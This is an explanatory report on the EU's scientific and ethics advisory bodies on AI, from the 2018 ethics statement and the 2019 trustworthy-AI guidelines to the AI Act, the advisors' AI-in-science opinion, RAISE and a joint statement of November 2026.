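# The EU's chief scientific advisors and the other bodies that advise the EU on AI

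## The two standing groups: chief scientific advisors and ethics advisers

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws. Once the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have adopted a law, the Commission oversees how governments and companies apply it. A President leads the Commission, each of the other Commissioners is responsible for a policy area, and departments called directorates-general do the daily work. The Commission has drawn on four groups of outside experts for advice on artificial intelligence (AI). Two are standing groups that advise on many subjects: the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which dates from 2015, and the older European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which dates from 1991. The third, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, was temporary and sat from 2018 to 2020.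 The newest is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, provides for the panel. The Act imposes more duties on systems and models that pose more risk. The Commission's AI Office enforces its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products.

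The Commission relies on outside experts because so much of its work is technical. The EU runs few public services and acts mostly by setting common rules, and rules on subjects such as pesticides or car emissions require scientific expertise. In *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions*, Alessandro Allegra (2026), a science policy researcher at University College London who has also worked at the Commission, traces the present way of using experts to the food scares of the 1990s, above all mad cow disease in 1996. Before then, he writes, the same institutions usually judged how dangerous a food was and decided what to do about it, and they often hid the scientific uncertainties from the public. The EU responded by separating the two jobs. A new agency, the European Food Safety Authority, assesses the risk, and the Commission decides what to do. Since then, much of the authority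 of EU expert bodies has depended on their independence.

### From one adviser to seven

In 2009 José Manuel Barroso, then the Commission's President, announced that he wanted a chief scientific adviser, and he later appointed Anne Glover, a Scottish microbiologist. By Allegra's account, she had a very broad brief and few resources. Her brief also overlapped with the work of the research department and of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. She then had public disputes with members of the European Parliament and campaign groups over pesticides, hormone-disrupting chemicals and genetically modified organisms, and the Commission distanced itself from her views. In July 2014 several of those groups called for the post to be abolished, which they thought opaque and too powerful for one unaccountable person. Jean-Claude Juncker's incoming Commission did not renew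 it. Scientists protested, and in 2015 the Commission set up a committee instead.

The European Commission set up the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors through a 2015 decision, *On the setting up of the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors*, which it amended in 2018 and 2023. The group held its first plenary on 29 January 2016, according to EU Monitor's *Group of Chief Scientific Advisors*. It has five to seven members. When places fall vacant, the Commission publishes an open call for nominations, an independent identification committee helps to draw up a short list, and the Commissioner for research appoints the new members. Members sit in a personal capacity for up to three years and can serve a second term, up to a total of five years, or seven for the chair and deputy chair. They keep their university jobs. The Commission can ask for up to 40 days of their time a year, or 60 from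 the chair and deputy chair, and pays €450 for a full day.

Nearly the whole group changed on 16 May 2025. According to EU Reporter's *Renewal of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors*, six people joined Naomi Ellemers, a professor of social and behavioural sciences at Utrecht and the only member to stay on:

- Dimitra Simeonidou, high-performance networks, Bristol
- Rémy Slama, environmental health, Paris
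- Mangala Srinivas, cell biology and immunology, Wageningen
- Adam Izdebski, Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, Jena
- Martin Kahanec, Central European University and a labour studies institute in Bratislava
- Rafał Łukasik, Łukasiewicz Research Network, Warsaw

Simeonidou's field is the closest to computing, and none of the seven advisors has a listed post in AI research. This is a limited drawback because the advisors rely on others for evidence. They usually lack expertise in the subject of a request, as the Scientific Advice Mechanism acknowledges on its website. The Mechanism consists of the advisors, a consortium called SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies) that draws on more than 100 academies and learned societies across Europe, and a secretariat of five to eight Commission officials in the research department.

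### From a request to a recommendation

The route from question to advice appears in the European Commission's *From questions to answers* (2019), the mechanism's working guidelines.

The chief scientific advisors can take up a subject only when the Commission asks them to. Any Commissioner can request advice on any field of policy, through the Commissioner for research, provided that no existing body already advises on the subject. The advisors' chair can propose that the Commission consult them, sometimes at SAPEA's suggestion, but the Commission can decline. The European Parliament and the Council cannot request advice directly, though the Commission may consult the advisors on matters that those institutions consider of major importance.

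The secretariat then prepares the scoping paper with the department that wants the advice. The paper sets out the exact questions, the policy background, the deadline and the kind of document wanted. The advisors can ask for different questions or more time, or send the paper back for clarification. The Commissioner for research adopts the final version "in cooperation with the Advisors", which leaves open what happens if they disagree.

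One advisor then takes the lead, and SAPEA gathers the evidence. Its working group of specialists searches the literature, holds expert workshops and writes an evidence review report, which may set out policy options. The advisors accept only evidence that is publicly available by the time the advice is published. The lead advisor then drafts a scientific opinion based on this material. The opinion is usually much shorter than the review, and it makes recommendations and describes the uncertainties and, where relevant, minority scientific views. Allegra says the process is less orderly in practice than the guidelines suggest, with several steps running in parallel.

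Commission departments see the text before the advisors adopt it, and may check that it answers the questions and describes existing policy and law correctly. The advisors aim for consensus and record any dissent. Their chair sends the opinion to the Commissioner for research, who passes it to the other Commissioners, including the President. The secretariat publishes it with the evidence. The European Commission's *About the advisors* lists the results so far, on topics ranging from glyphosate and cybersecurity to cancer screening and the use of AI in science.

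The procedure ends there, and neither the 2015 decision nor the guidelines require the Commission to reply, give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or report later on what it did. The advisors' influence therefore depends on whether the department that asked for the advice still wants it when it arrives.

### The European Group on Ethics

The ethics group is much older than the group of chief scientific advisors. The Commission founded it on 20 November 1991 as a panel on the ethics of biotechnology, and in December 1997 gave it its present name and extended its remit to all of science and technology. Markus Frischhut, a professor of EU law in Innsbruck, has followed the group's mandates since then. Membership grew from six to fifteen, and until 2021 the Commission renewed the group for about five years at a time. The current mandate, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU)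 2021/156* (2021), has no end date, though a later Commission could change it.

Under this decision the Commission's President appoints up to 15 members, who may serve up to three terms of at most three years each. As with the chief scientific advisors, selection involves an open call and an identification committee. The members come from fields such as law and the natural and social sciences. The University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics* reports that in February 2025 President Ursula von der Leyen reappointed the group's chair for three more years. Nikola Biller-Andorno, one of the 15 who served from 2022 to 2025, is also still a member, according to the University of Zurich's *EGE Member Nikola Biller-Andorno contributes to Ethics Advisory Forum*. Members used to work unpaid, but the European Commission's *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024),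 an amendment of July 2024, gave them the same daily rate and yearly limits on working days as the chief scientific advisors.

The group advises the President and the Commissioners as a whole. Each opinion begins with a request that sets its scope and a time limit. The members review the state of the science, examine the ethical issues and make recommendations. They decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by simple majority, in which case members who disagree may attach a signed minority opinion. The finished opinion goes to the President, the European Parliament and the Council, and the group publishes it immediately. On urgent matters the group can issue a short statement, as it did on AI in 2018. The Commission has no duty to reply to the ethics group or to the chief scientific advisors. For the ethics group, the decision requires only that the relevant departments be informed of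 its recommendations.

Accounts differ on whether the group can choose its own subjects. The 2016 mandate allowed it to work at the Commission's request, or at the request of the group's chair "with the agreement of the Commission services". EU Monitor's *European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (High Level) (EGE)*, last updated in 2023, still uses that wording. But according to the menu on the group's current website, the group either receives a request or "works on its own initiative". The menu appears on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which presents the group's AI advice of November 2026.

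Under the law in force, the group may propose a subject on its own initiative, but the responsible Commission department has to agree before the work goes ahead. The website leaves out this condition. Article 2 of the 2021 decision mentions the group's own initiative, but in the same sentence requires the chair to agree the work with the department. Article 7(3) repeats the condition for the work programme, "including ethical analyses suggested on the own initiative" of the group. The 2024 amendment rewrote other paragraphs of Article 7, on meetings and public round tables, but left both of these provisions unchanged. Frischhut wrote that the need for agreement "might sound like a veto right", and thought that an advisory body should be able to speak on whatever it considers important. He also allowed that the rule might not have caused much trouble up to then.

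The ethics group now has a support structure, the Ethics Advice Mechanism, that closely resembles the scientific one. The group makes the recommendations, a secretariat in the Commission coordinates, and a project called SAEGE gathers the knowledge, roughly as SAPEA does for the chief scientific advisors. CORDIS's *Guiding EU policy through ethical insight*, an entry in the EU's database of research projects, describes literature reviews, expert consultations and full evidence reports. SAEGE is also building a network of ethics bodies and a system that scans social media and the web for emerging issues. The grant terms, in CORDIS's *Support for the Activities of the European Group on Ethics (EGE)*, provide full funding for up to four years. SAEGE provides evidence at the Commission's request and may set out options but not policy recommendations. It must also monitor and report on the uptake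 of the ethics group's work, and neither group's rules include a similar task. This will leave a record of which recommendations the Commission used, though nobody has to explain why the others weren't used.

Both groups have their secretariat in the Commission's research department, DG Research and Innovation. AI policy belongs to another department, DG CONNECT, which handles digital affairs and houses the AI Office. The Commissioner in charge of digital policy can ask the chief scientific advisors for advice, and DG CONNECT would then help to write the scoping paper. DG CONNECT officials can also ask to attend the ethics group's meetings. But the ethics group needs the research department's consent to take up a subject of its own, and DG CONNECT does not have to consult either group before it drafts a rule on AI. Frischhut recalls that the ethics group used to belong to an office reporting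 directly to the President. He considers its later move to the research department sensible in terms of content but arguably a demotion.

### Allegra on fragmentation and independence

Allegra's June 2026 study offers a case for general bodies of this sort. He argues that EU science advice is fragmented. Separate agencies cover food, medicines, chemicals, the environment and infectious disease, and each has a mandate limited to its own field, so a question that spans several fields doesn't clearly belong to any of them. He concludes that the specialised bodies need to work alongside others with a cross-cutting, strategic remit, that all of them should cooperate more closely, and that this requires adequate funding.

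The list of agencies supports the first half of this well. Allegra's other main example, the COVID-19 pandemic, supports a slightly different point. He cites the Commission's 2021 finding that evidence in the early months was "patchy, sometimes contradictory and often confusing", but the Commission was describing differences between member states, which another committee in Brussels would do little about. Allegra recognises this, which is why he also wants stronger advisory capacity in national and regional governments.

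A general adviser can also easily intrude on the specialists' remit, as Glover did. The 2015 decision guards against this by ruling out requests that duplicate the advice of existing bodies. If read strictly, this rule slightly narrows what the chief scientific advisors can advise on each time a new specialist body on AI is created.

The study's second theme is the tension between independence and policy relevance. Advisers who keep their distance from officials have more authority as scientists, but they may answer a question that nobody in government is asking, or answer it too late. Advisers who work inside the Commission know what it needs and when. The Joint Research Centre has that access, but critics have asked how far it can contradict the Commission while being part of it. Allegra presents the Scientific Advice Mechanism as a compromise in which SAPEA handles the evidence, the advisors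 handle the recommendations, and the secretariat deals with the departments so that the advisors do not have to. He thinks this only partly eases the tension.

That seems right, and the procedure shows where the pressure could enter. The Commissioner for research helps adopt the questions, and officials read the draft before it is final, though they are supposed to correct only facts about policy and law. The written rules can't show whether officials keep to that, and Allegra's article, an institutional history that grew out of his doctoral thesis, does not measure how often the Commission follows the advice. The article also leaves out the ethics group, where the same trade-off is easier to see. The group's members decide what goes into an opinion, but they need a Commission department's agreement to write one on a subject they choose themselves.

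## The ethics statement and the AI expert group, 2018 to 2020

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies was the first of the four bodies to publish advice on AI. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*, dated 9 March 2018, is about 20 pages long. The statement's rapporteur, or lead drafter, was Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology at Delft.

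By then many organisations had written ethical principles for AI, among them the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute with its 23 Asilomar principles, and companies such as IBM and Microsoft. Some national governments had passed laws on self-driving cars, while others had not yet looked at the subject. The ethics group called this a patchwork of disparate initiatives. It feared "ethics shopping", in which developers move their work to places with lower standards. It also warned that the debate would leave out other interests if particular regions, disciplines or industry actors dominated it. It therefore asked the Commission to start a broad public process leading to a common, internationally recognised ethical and legal framework, and to examine whether existing law was enough.

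The quotation marks around "autonomous" in the title reflect the group's main philosophical argument. The group defines autonomy as the capacity to set one's own norms and choose one's own goals, and holds that only human beings have it. On this view, a machine that runs without supervision is highly automated but not autonomous, so it cannot have a person's moral standing or take over a person's responsibility. The group concluded that people must be able to intervene in decisions about people, and that managing humans the way a factory manages objects would be unethical even if it were technically possible. Someone who thinks a machine could one day choose its own goals would reject the claim that only humans can be autonomous, though the conclusion about human responsibility might still be defensible on other grounds.

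The group then proposed nine principles, which it based on the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights:

- Human dignity: limits on classifying people by algorithm and on letting them mistake a machine for a person
- Autonomy: people choose whether, when and how to delegate decisions to machines
- Responsibility: AI serves the social and environmental good, as democratic deliberation defines it
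- Justice, equity and solidarity: equal access, shared benefits and early correction of biased data
- Democracy: public debate settles the key decisions on regulation
- Rule of law and accountability: clear liability, and redress for people whom AI harms
- Security, safety, and bodily and mental integrity: strict testing before release
- Data protection and privacy: informed consent and freedom from surveillance
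- Sustainability: priority for environmental protection

The ethics group said that humans must stay in control of autonomous weapons, and so remain morally responsible, and that the debate now had to establish what meaningful human control is. It reported that most countries in the UN talks in Geneva had endorsed a ban on weapons that require no such control, but it did not call for a ban itself. It added that the software in these weapons differs little from that in civilian systems.

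### A second group, under the digital department

The Commission published the call for members of a new AI expert group on 9 March 2018, the same day as the ethics statement, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Three days later, TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described the statement as the cornerstone of future ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, coordinated the new group at the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, so she knows the process first-hand but also has some stake in defending it.

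She gives two reasons for a separate group. The first is that Denmark, Finland, Germany and others had begun their own work on AI ethics, and a company selling across the EU's single market could not tell which principles to follow. The Commission had promised an ethical and legal framework in its AI strategy of April 2018, and it wanted one European text. The second is that the ethics group, which consisted of academics, had produced principles, but developers need to know how to protect "human autonomy" or ensure "transparency" in practice. Working that out required engineers, lawyers, companies that build and use AI, and the trade unions and consumer groups whose members are affected by AI.

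The AI expert group first met in June 2018. The Commission wanted two documents from it: ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and national governments. The first draft of the guidelines was due within six months and the final version three months later, a schedule Smuha admits was very short for such a large group. The ethics group's representative presented that group's statement at the first meeting. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says the guidelines build in particular on the work of the ethics group and the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency.

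### From nine principles to a checklist

The nine principles reached the guidelines through an outside project, AI4People. Its lead author was Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who also sat on the AI expert group. The project combined the nine with 36 principles from other documents and sorted them under four headings from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. It added a fifth, explicability, which covers whether people can understand a system and who is responsible for it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, adopted all five and derived ten requirements from them.

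The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The duty to do good, which Smuha counts among the most disputed points, had gone. The ten requirements became seven, mainly through mergers. Matching the lists by content gives roughly this:

| Final requirement (2019) | Draft requirements (2018) | Closest principles in the ethics statement |
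|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy | Autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | Security, safety and integrity |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; data governance | Data protection and privacy |
| Transparency | Transparency | Human dignity; autonomy |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Design for all; non-discrimination | Justice, equity and solidarity |
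| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None | Sustainability; democracy |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility; rule of law and accountability |

The guidelines kept most of the ethics group's content but addressed it to organisations. The ethics group had wanted public deliberation to decide what AI should be for. The guidelines instead cover how organisations can build and use AI responsibly once they have decided to do so. The public took part through a six-week online consultation on the draft, which drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

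The ethics group argued from human dignity that people must know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine, and the AI expert group later turned this principle into a checklist item. In its December draft, the expert group discussed the principle under "covert AI systems" and made developers and deployers responsible for it. In the final guidelines, it placed the principle under transparency. The guidelines' trial assessment list included a question on whether developers had told users, through a disclaimer or in some other way, that they were interacting with an AI system and not another human.

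The group had hoped to try out the list on a few real systems before publishing it, but ran out of time. Instead, it held a pilot from June to December 2019 with more than 350 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Their feedback led to a shorter list with plainer questions. The web version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, also separates legal obligations from recommendations. Organisations fill it in themselves and can add or leave out questions.

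The second document, with 33 policy and investment recommendations, followed on 26 June 2019. In it, the group went beyond voluntary guidance and asked the EU to explore binding rules for the uses of AI that most worried the group. For systems with a significant impact on people's lives, it wanted the EU to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and checks before use. It also proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

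### Who sat on the group

The Commission chose 52 members from 28 countries, and 44 percent of them were women. Counts of their affiliations vary. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus, or 26 with the lobby associations, and only four specialists in ethics. Thierry Breton, then the Commissioner for the internal market, gave the official figures for the group's final membership in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). Of the 50 members, 23 came from industry, 17 from academia, and 10 from civil society and public bodies.

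EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counts 56 members: 26 business representatives, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. The higher total probably includes both members who left and their replacements, since the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list. The differences between the counts hardly affect the argument, because business held 46 to 50 percent of the seats in each.

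Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC on the group, thought this far too much. She pointed out that the software company SAP in effect had three representatives: its own expert, the trade association DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. One of them, Floridi, said that funders had no influence on his work.

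Breton defended the selection. Candidates needed proven competence in AI, and those who applied as individuals had to declare their interests, which the Commission then checked for conflicts. He wrote that the two documents covered research, business, law and data protection as well as ethics, and that covering industry properly required companies of different sizes and sectors. Smuha adds that companies would be the ones applying the voluntary guidelines. That is a good reason to include them, but it doesn't explain why they needed nearly half the seats. Internal documents that EUobserver saw show that the Commission had first planned for fewer corporate members and more from civil society. The call for experts had published the selection criteria, although a trade union member complained that nobody knew them. The Commission refused to release the declarations of interests, so outsiders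 still cannot check how it applied the rule on conflicts.

### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities on the group, made the most serious accusation against it. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic facial identification and covert AI systems. Industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. EUobserver reports that the chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry representatives threatened to leave if the word stayed in.

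Pachl confirms part of this. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, made sure that "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment at the time and later praised the group as very diverse. The evidence comes from members who lost the argument, but they belonged to different organisations and their accounts agree.

The published texts mostly fit this account. The December draft discusses citizen scoring, covert AI, identification without consent and autonomous weapons under the milder heading of "critical concerns", and notes that members disagreed about how worrying they were. The final guidelines still give examples of such concerns. They also state that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system should not go ahead in that form. Metzinger's complaint that nothing non-negotiable remained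 therefore goes slightly too far. The group did lose a list of specific uses that the absolute principles rule out. This is a large loss, because a company that wants to build a scoring system is unlikely to conclude on its own that the system violates human dignity. In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) acknowledged the passage on trade-offs but called the guidelines strongly industry-dominated. He quoted the ethics group's warning from the year before about letting industry dominate the debate.

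It is harder to blame industry for the cut to the draft's section on long-term risks, which covered artificial consciousness, machines that act on their own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The group called these improbable but potentially very harmful. In the final text the section shrank to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, had threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. Smuha writes that members argued over it until the last hour of their last meeting, and that divisions on the most controversial points often didn't follow the interest groups. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final version. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) expressed disappointment with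 the result.

Metzinger called the wider pattern "ethics washing". He told university leaders, in a speech reported by Times Higher Education, that he meant companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. He thought politicians sometimes did the same.

Smuha answers that the Commission had asked this group for non-binding guidelines, so critics of their voluntary nature were blaming the wrong people, and that the same experts later recommended binding rules. She also stresses that the group adopted its texts by consensus, so no camp could impose its views on the others. This defence seems only half right, because a consensus rule protects a minority from being outvoted but also gives power to any bloc that threatens to walk out, which is how Metzinger says the red lines disappeared. But any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and no one did,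 including Metzinger.

Despite his accusation, he called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" in an April 2019 article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, though he also described them as a compromise he was not proud of. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, he still considered Europe's basic idea exactly right. The idea was that Europe might be able to sell trustworthy technology if American and Chinese technology could not be trusted ethically.

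### What reached the AI Act

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI that proposed checks on high-risk systems before they go on sale. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher on the group, welcomed the checks in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. But they complained that the Commission had written the paper without direct input from the group, had not waited for its final results, and had left members to read about it in the press. The White Paper also left out the 720 professorships and autonomous weapons. They concluded that the few ethicists on the group had been a fig leaf. The Commission calls the group's work central to its approach to AI. That is true of the general framework of trustworthy AI and the seven requirements, but much less true of the group's detailed proposals.

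The AI Act followed the same pattern. According to EUobserver, the Commission used five of the seven requirements in its April 2021 proposal. It left out environmental and social wellbeing, which it considered too vague for a legal act. The final law requires providers of high-risk systems to meet standards on data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and robustness. All seven requirements appear in its preamble, but only as non-binding principles. The rule on disguised machines also became law, as Article 50. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) quotes the draft version, Article 52, which requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.

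Most of the red lines reappeared in the Act in some form. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, a practice the ethics group had condemned in 2018 and compared to a caste system. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and responses to terrorist threats. Disguised AI is subject to the disclosure duty rather than a ban. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The AI expert group deserves only part of the credit, since Parliament and the national governments negotiated the final list. Still, the binding prohibitions are evidence against the view that the Commission, at least, used the guidelines to avoid regulation. Companies may well have hoped to avoid it, and the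 bans took effect only in February 2025, nearly six years later than Metzinger wanted.

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year in June 2019, and it ended in July 2020. The group's final publications were the assessment list and a paper applying the recommendations to the public sector, health care and manufacturing. The AI Alliance, an online forum of more than 4,000 people that had commented on the group's drafts, continued after the group ended. The group's members had described the guidelines as a living document in need of regular updates, but the group no longer existed to update them. The Commission proposed the AI Act nine months later, so the group never gave a collective opinion on the law that took over its requirements.

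## What the chief scientific advisors have said on AI, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, while Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission asked its chief scientific advisors how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science. Margrethe Vestager, the Executive Vice-President for digital policy, made the request, which did not cover how to regulate AI. Iliana Ivanova, who became research commissioner that autumn, joined it. The Act was going to exempt systems used solely for research, so it would mostly not apply to the subject of the request.

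The Commission asked what AI could do for scientific productivity and for society, how AI might change the scientific process, how to prepare scientists' education and careers, and what the Commission itself should do to help researchers adopt AI. The wording implied that wider use of AI was desirable.

### Scientific Opinion No. 15

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors replied in April 2024 with Scientific Opinion No. 15, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU*. Group members Nicole Grobert (materials science), Maarja Kruusmaa (robotics) and Alberto Melloni (history of Christianity) led the work. They relied on SAPEA for evidence. Its working group reviewed the literature between October 2023 and January 2024. SAPEA also held four expert workshops and had outside scientists review its report.

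The advisors worried most about researchers' access to AI. Companies build most of the significant machine learning systems because they have the computing power and data that universities lack. Researchers who use a company's closed model depend on that company, and they often can't reproduce the model's results or check how it reached them. The advisors feared that a few firms would control both the tools of research and the knowledge scientists produce with them.

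Their main proposal was the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), a publicly funded institute that would give researchers at public universities and non-profit institutes computing power, cloud storage, carefully collected datasets, training, and access to experts from other disciplines. The advisors described it as a distributed "CERN for AI in research", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Unlike CERN, which is built around huge instruments on one site, EDIRAS would be a network that new sites could join, with no single flagship goal. It would help scientists in any field, especially fields where AI is still rare.

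A second new body, the European AI in Science Council, would fund research quickly enough to respond to developments abroad. The institute got most of the attention. The German engineering academy, acatech, titled its notice *We need a new European institute for AI in science*.

The opinion also contains many smaller recommendations, among them:

- Mandatory watermarks that separate AI-generated data from other data
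- Strict guidelines limiting the use of AI in peer review and in the assessment of grant applications
- A ban on using children's personal and research data for commercial profiling, even with their parents' permission
- Deals with companies that open private data to public research
- Funding for models that need little computing power

The case for EDIRAS is stronger on fairness than on results. The advisors thought AI was likely to raise scientific productivity but acknowledged that conclusive evidence was still lacking. They also found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to use Europe's existing tools and facilities. Better information could therefore solve some of the problem, and it costs far less than a new institute. The recommendations did not say how much EDIRAS would cost, so readers could not compare the costs of the two options.

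Ethics takes up little of the advice. The advisors wrote that they took European values as given and would not restate them each time. They did ask the Commission to keep its new guidelines on generative AI in research and the AI expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines up to date. They also wanted tools for monitoring and reporting misuse, such as bioweapons development, fraud, hacking, deepfakes and aggressive military uses.

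All of these are harms that people do with AI, and none of the recommendations deals with a system that escapes its operators' control. The advisors did propose a permanent EU unit to monitor AI in research, including its risks. They thought the AI Office, then only weeks old, could help with AI in general, but that research needed its own monitoring.

They also wrote that AI could help scientific advisers like themselves summarise large amounts of evidence quickly, but that a government would then be acting on conclusions whose origin nobody could fully examine. They suggested guidelines on accountability and better training for scientists and policymakers.

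### From EDIRAS to RAISE

The European Commission published the main follow-up, *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*, eighteen months later, on 8 October 2025. According to a footnote, the Scientific Advice Mechanism's recommendations informed the strategy, but the footnote does not specify which ones. The centrepiece is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" meant to pool computing power, data, talent and research funding from the EU, national governments and the private sector. Leading researchers in a field such as materials science would form a network and get access to these resources together.

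RAISE, like EDIRAS, is spread across many sites and open to all disciplines, but it gives equal weight to research on AI itself and relies on private partners from the start. The Commission set aside €108 million for a pilot in 2026 and 2027, a small sum compared with the more than €8 billion that Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, had put into AI since 2021. The Commission said it would aim for "significant and dedicated" funding in the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

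| The advisors' proposal (2024) | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EDIRAS, a publicly funded distributed institute | RAISE, a virtual institute with public and private resources, in its pilot phase |
| A council to fund AI in all sciences | Pilot funding through Horizon Europe; the strategy plans an academic advisory board |
| A unit that monitors AI in research and makes recommendations | The RAISE Observatory, an online platform |
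| Regular updates of the guidelines on generative AI in research | A fourth version |
| Regular updates of the 2019 ethics guidelines | The 2025 strategy still cites the 2019 text |

It is hard to tell how much of this the advisors caused. The Commission called for a European policy on AI in science in a brief of December 2023, four months before the opinion came out. Others had already proposed a "CERN for AI", and the strategy also cites two major reports on the EU economy. The updated guidelines are also weak evidence of the advisors' influence, because the Commission planned from the start to keep updating them. The latest version, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. The advisors probably helped a project that parts of the Commission already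 wanted, and made it more specific.

At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, the Commission expanded the private side of RAISE by opening a scheme in which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, software licences, data or money to researchers. The first to sign up included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the publisher Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Mistral and CERN also announced a joint model for physics. Donors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, and the Commission will review the scheme every year.

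The advisors had recommended partnerships with companies, so the pledges are consistent with their advice. But they had wanted a public institute mainly because European researchers depended too much on large technology firms. Free access to a firm's model does little to reduce that dependence, because the firm can withdraw the licence or change the model. Any reduction will depend largely on how far public money replaces donations after 2027.

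In the strategy, the Commission also promised to ask the European Group on Ethics for an opinion on AI in science. In November 2026, more than a year later, the Ethics Advice Mechanism listed no such opinion among the group's recent or forthcoming advice. The forthcoming advice was on science and democracy, and on ultra-processed food.

### AI in crisis management

In December 2025 the seven members who then made up the group issued their next publication on AI, a six-page statement titled *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), to accompany a SAPEA evidence review. Both addressed what part AI should play in emergency and crisis management. SAPEA's working group delivered its review to Maciej Popowski, the head of the Commission's civil protection and humanitarian aid department, according to the University of Klagenfurt's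 *Academies encourage the European Commission to adopt a careful and ethical approach*.

In ALLEA's *Academies Encourage the European Commission to Adopt a Careful and Ethical Approach*, Tina Comes, who chaired the working group, said that crisis data are fragmented and that AI "cannot easily bridge" the gaps. She said that responders need to prepare their data and connect their systems before AI can support decisions effectively. They have to do this before an emergency, because they won't have time to reconcile incompatible databases during one.

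Her point also implies a limit to what a better model can achieve. If two countries record damage or evacuations differently, or one doesn't share its records, a more capable system still lacks the information, and it may make matters worse by producing a confident answer from incomplete data. Comes's remarks are compatible with using AI for decision support, where the system informs the people who decide.

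### The joint statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the chief scientific advisors and the ethics group published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence: Governing for safety, security and human agency*. It addressed AI as a whole, after earlier advice on particular uses. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the Commission described a joint statement by the two groups as unusual on its news page. Both groups need the Commission's request or consent, so it presumably wanted the statement or at least accepted it.

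The two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism, their case is that AI systems are becoming more capable, more widespread and more able to operate without supervision. People, organisations and societies are also coming to depend on these systems, including in public services, critical infrastructure and crisis management. The groups call AI an exceptional technology because it develops so fast and affects every part of life.

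The second reason is weaker than the first. Electricity and the internet also reached every part of life, and governments regulated both with fairly ordinary laws. Speed is a harder problem, because the AI Act took three years from proposal to adoption and a model can change a great deal in that time. Growing dependence adds to the problem, because a regulator will hesitate to switch off a system that a hospital or an electricity network needs.

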